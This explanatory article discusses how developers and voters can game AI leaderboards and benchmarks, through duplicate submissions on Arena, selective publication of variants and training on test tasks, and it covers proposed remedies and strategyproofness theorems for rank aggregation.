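Hays and colleagues study near-copies under conditions that favour the Bradley-Terry model. Votes follow it exactly, every pair meets equally often, and identical copies have identical strengths. Each developer chooses how many copies to submit and wants to have the top model on the leaderboards it cares about, such as the overall list or the list of open-weight models.

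Even then, copies help a developer because each one receives its own votes and may score well by luck. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. A copy also changes the competition that every other model faces, but Hays and colleagues prove that this effect is small with enough models and votes. Submitting another copy then helps the developer whenever the original has a real chance of winning and the developer isn't already sure to win.

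A simulation of this kind of duplication used the scores that Arena published on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. On the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, adding one extra copy of a model raised some models by about eight places on average. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, and models at the very top or bottom of any list gained little.

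Under the proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer ranks its own models. The site fits scores as usual, and if a model scores above one that its developer ranked higher, the site lowers its score to match. Suppose a developer ranks copy 1 ahead of copy 2, and they score 1495 and 1510. Copy 2 drops to 1495. If the scores were reversed, neither would change. The developer's best score is always copy 1's, so adding copy 2 doesn't give the developer another chance at a higher score. In simulations, the average gain from copies was close to zero, although some models still rose by about two places.

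If developers rank their models correctly, the remedy also makes the overall ranking more accurate. But a wrong list can keep a good model too low in the ranking, however many votes it receives. Developers may also have a reason to misreport. Suppose a company's best model is closed and its second-best has open weights. If the company lists the closed model first and that model gets an unluckily low score, the open model could be pushed down with it and lose first place among open models.

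Hays and colleagues suggest that the site either ignore the developer's list when the models' confidence intervals don't overlap or apply the correction separately on each leaderboard. The second repair may put two models in different orders on different leaderboards, which could confuse readers. Neither repair settles what to do when developers add models and revise their lists over time. You-Rank-We-Rank also wouldn't fix the problem in the table above, where copies of C help B no matter how many votes there are.

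### What developers did on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers were testing several unreleased variants on Arena and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, but they also ran a direct test by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them.

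LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct but doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. The company also said that all developers could test variants, and that larger laboratories tested more because they developed more.

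The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested gains of 50 points or more. LMArena objected that the size of these gains depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived.

LMArena's figure is plausible if the variants are equally good. On the September 2026 leaderboard, a model with about 2,900 votes had a margin of error of 11 points, which implies a standard error of 5.6. On average, the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would score about 2.25 standard errors, or 13 points, too high. An advantage of about that size matters near the top of the leaderboard, where the top ten models spanned 15 points that month and 11 extra points would have lifted the ninth model level with the third.

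Real differences between variants complicate the argument. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This defence works only if the public gets the model that visitors rated. In April 2025 LMArena said, in a statement reposted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference. LMArena then added the publicly available version.

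Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every variant's score and cap the number of variants each developer could test at once, for example at three. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets developers test several variants and withdraw them. But Arena marks a tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. A developer that wants a score listed before the release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. New votes correct well for luck because the developer didn't use them to choose the variant, but the old votes still inflate the score slightly if the site keeps them.

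### Counting the tasks a developer would need

Developers who test variants also collect visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. Fixed benchmarks have a similar weakness, because a developer can train a model on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues ask how many tasks a developer would have to include in a given model's training for it to come first.

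This matches a known problem in voting theory called shift bribery, in which someone pays voters to move one candidate up their rankings. The tasks are the voters, and training on a task moves the model to the top of that task's ranking. Finding the cheapest set of tasks is NP-hard under Borda's rule, and therefore also under mean win rate when no systems tie. The developer must close the gap to every rival, and different tasks may help more against different rivals. But this hardness gives little practical protection, because the researchers found the exact answer for two real benchmarks with standard optimization software.

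They treated each model in turn as the one its developer wanted to promote, and assumed that training on a task raised its score there to 100% and changed nothing else. The table gives the median number of tasks needed:

| Rule | MMLU: 57 subjects, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard: 24 tasks, 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
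| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Pairwise majority here requires the model to beat or tie every rival. A model that comes first on at least half the tasks always meets this requirement, so it never needs more than 12 of 24 tasks or 29 of 57. The typical model needed that maximum on both benchmarks. A high median score likewise requires good results on only about half the tasks.

Average scores have no such limit, but a perfect score on one task can make up for weak results on several others. Suppose the leader averages 72% on the 24 tasks and another model scores 40% on each. The second model trails by 24 × 32 = 768 points in total. If training on a task raises its score there to 100%, it gains 60 points per task and overtakes the leader after training on 13 tasks.

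Under mean win rate, a perfect score on a task counts the same as any other first place, and a leading model beats nearly every other model on most tasks. Suppose the leader has a mean win rate of 95% and a second model beats half the field. If the second model trains on a share *f* of the tasks and comes first on them, its mean win rate rises to about *f* + (1 − *f*)/2. To reach 95%, it would have to train on 90% of the tasks, or 22 of the 24.

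These medians describe typical models, most of which had little chance of winning. The rules differ less for models that are already close to the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on at most five tasks could bring 0.49% of models to the top under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority, but the uncertainty in both figures is too large to tell which rule is safer. Under the average and the median, the share was about 1%. An evaluator should therefore examine the top contenders' results separately.

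The table also depends on assumptions about training. A developer might need more tasks than it suggests if leaked questions raise a score only partly, or fewer if training on one task also improves results on similar ones.

### Why mean win rate passes one test and fails two

Mean win rate resists narrow training because a model must beat many others on almost every task to rank high. But it also depends on which models are included, so adding or duplicating one can change the order of the others. Average scores on fixed scales avoid this problem but are more vulnerable to narrow training.

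Gordienko and colleagues report that HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard launched in 2025, used average scores because mean win rate depended on which models were included and reacted to small changes in scores. Average scores are a reasonable choice if the test questions are private or change often, but the case for mean win rate is stronger if the questions are public and the list of systems is stable.

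One compromise, a Bradley-Terry fit that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models, may reduce the damage from copies without removing it. When Fleisig and colleagues tried it, the largest rise from adding up to ten copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average rise grew slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

### Dishonest votes

These three tests assume the votes are honest. Where anyone can vote, people may try to move a model up or down by voting against their real opinions. Fleisig and colleagues recommend that sites verify voters, block automated accounts and look for people whose votes consistently favour one model. They also suggest giving each group of similar prompts equal weight, so that many questions of one kind can't dominate the ranking.

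Changing the voting rule can't fully remove the incentive to submit a false ranking. Eberl and Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, extend the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from single winners to full rankings. They assume that voters want the final ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs as possible. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever reduce those disagreements by submitting a false ranking. With five or more systems and an even number of voters, no strategyproof rule can treat all voters alike and always follow a unanimous preference. The same holds for four systems when the number of voters is a multiple of four.

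A second theorem covers rules that return the majority relation whenever it forms a ranking, such as Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs. None of them is strategyproof if there are at least four systems and at least nine voters, except possibly with 10, 12, 14 or 16 voters.

These results show that a voter can benefit from lying in some profile, but not how often such a lie exists or how easily a voter could find it. Kemeny's rule also satisfies a weaker condition, which rules out only lies that move the result more directly towards the voter's own ranking. On a public site, the evaluator still has to protect the voting process.
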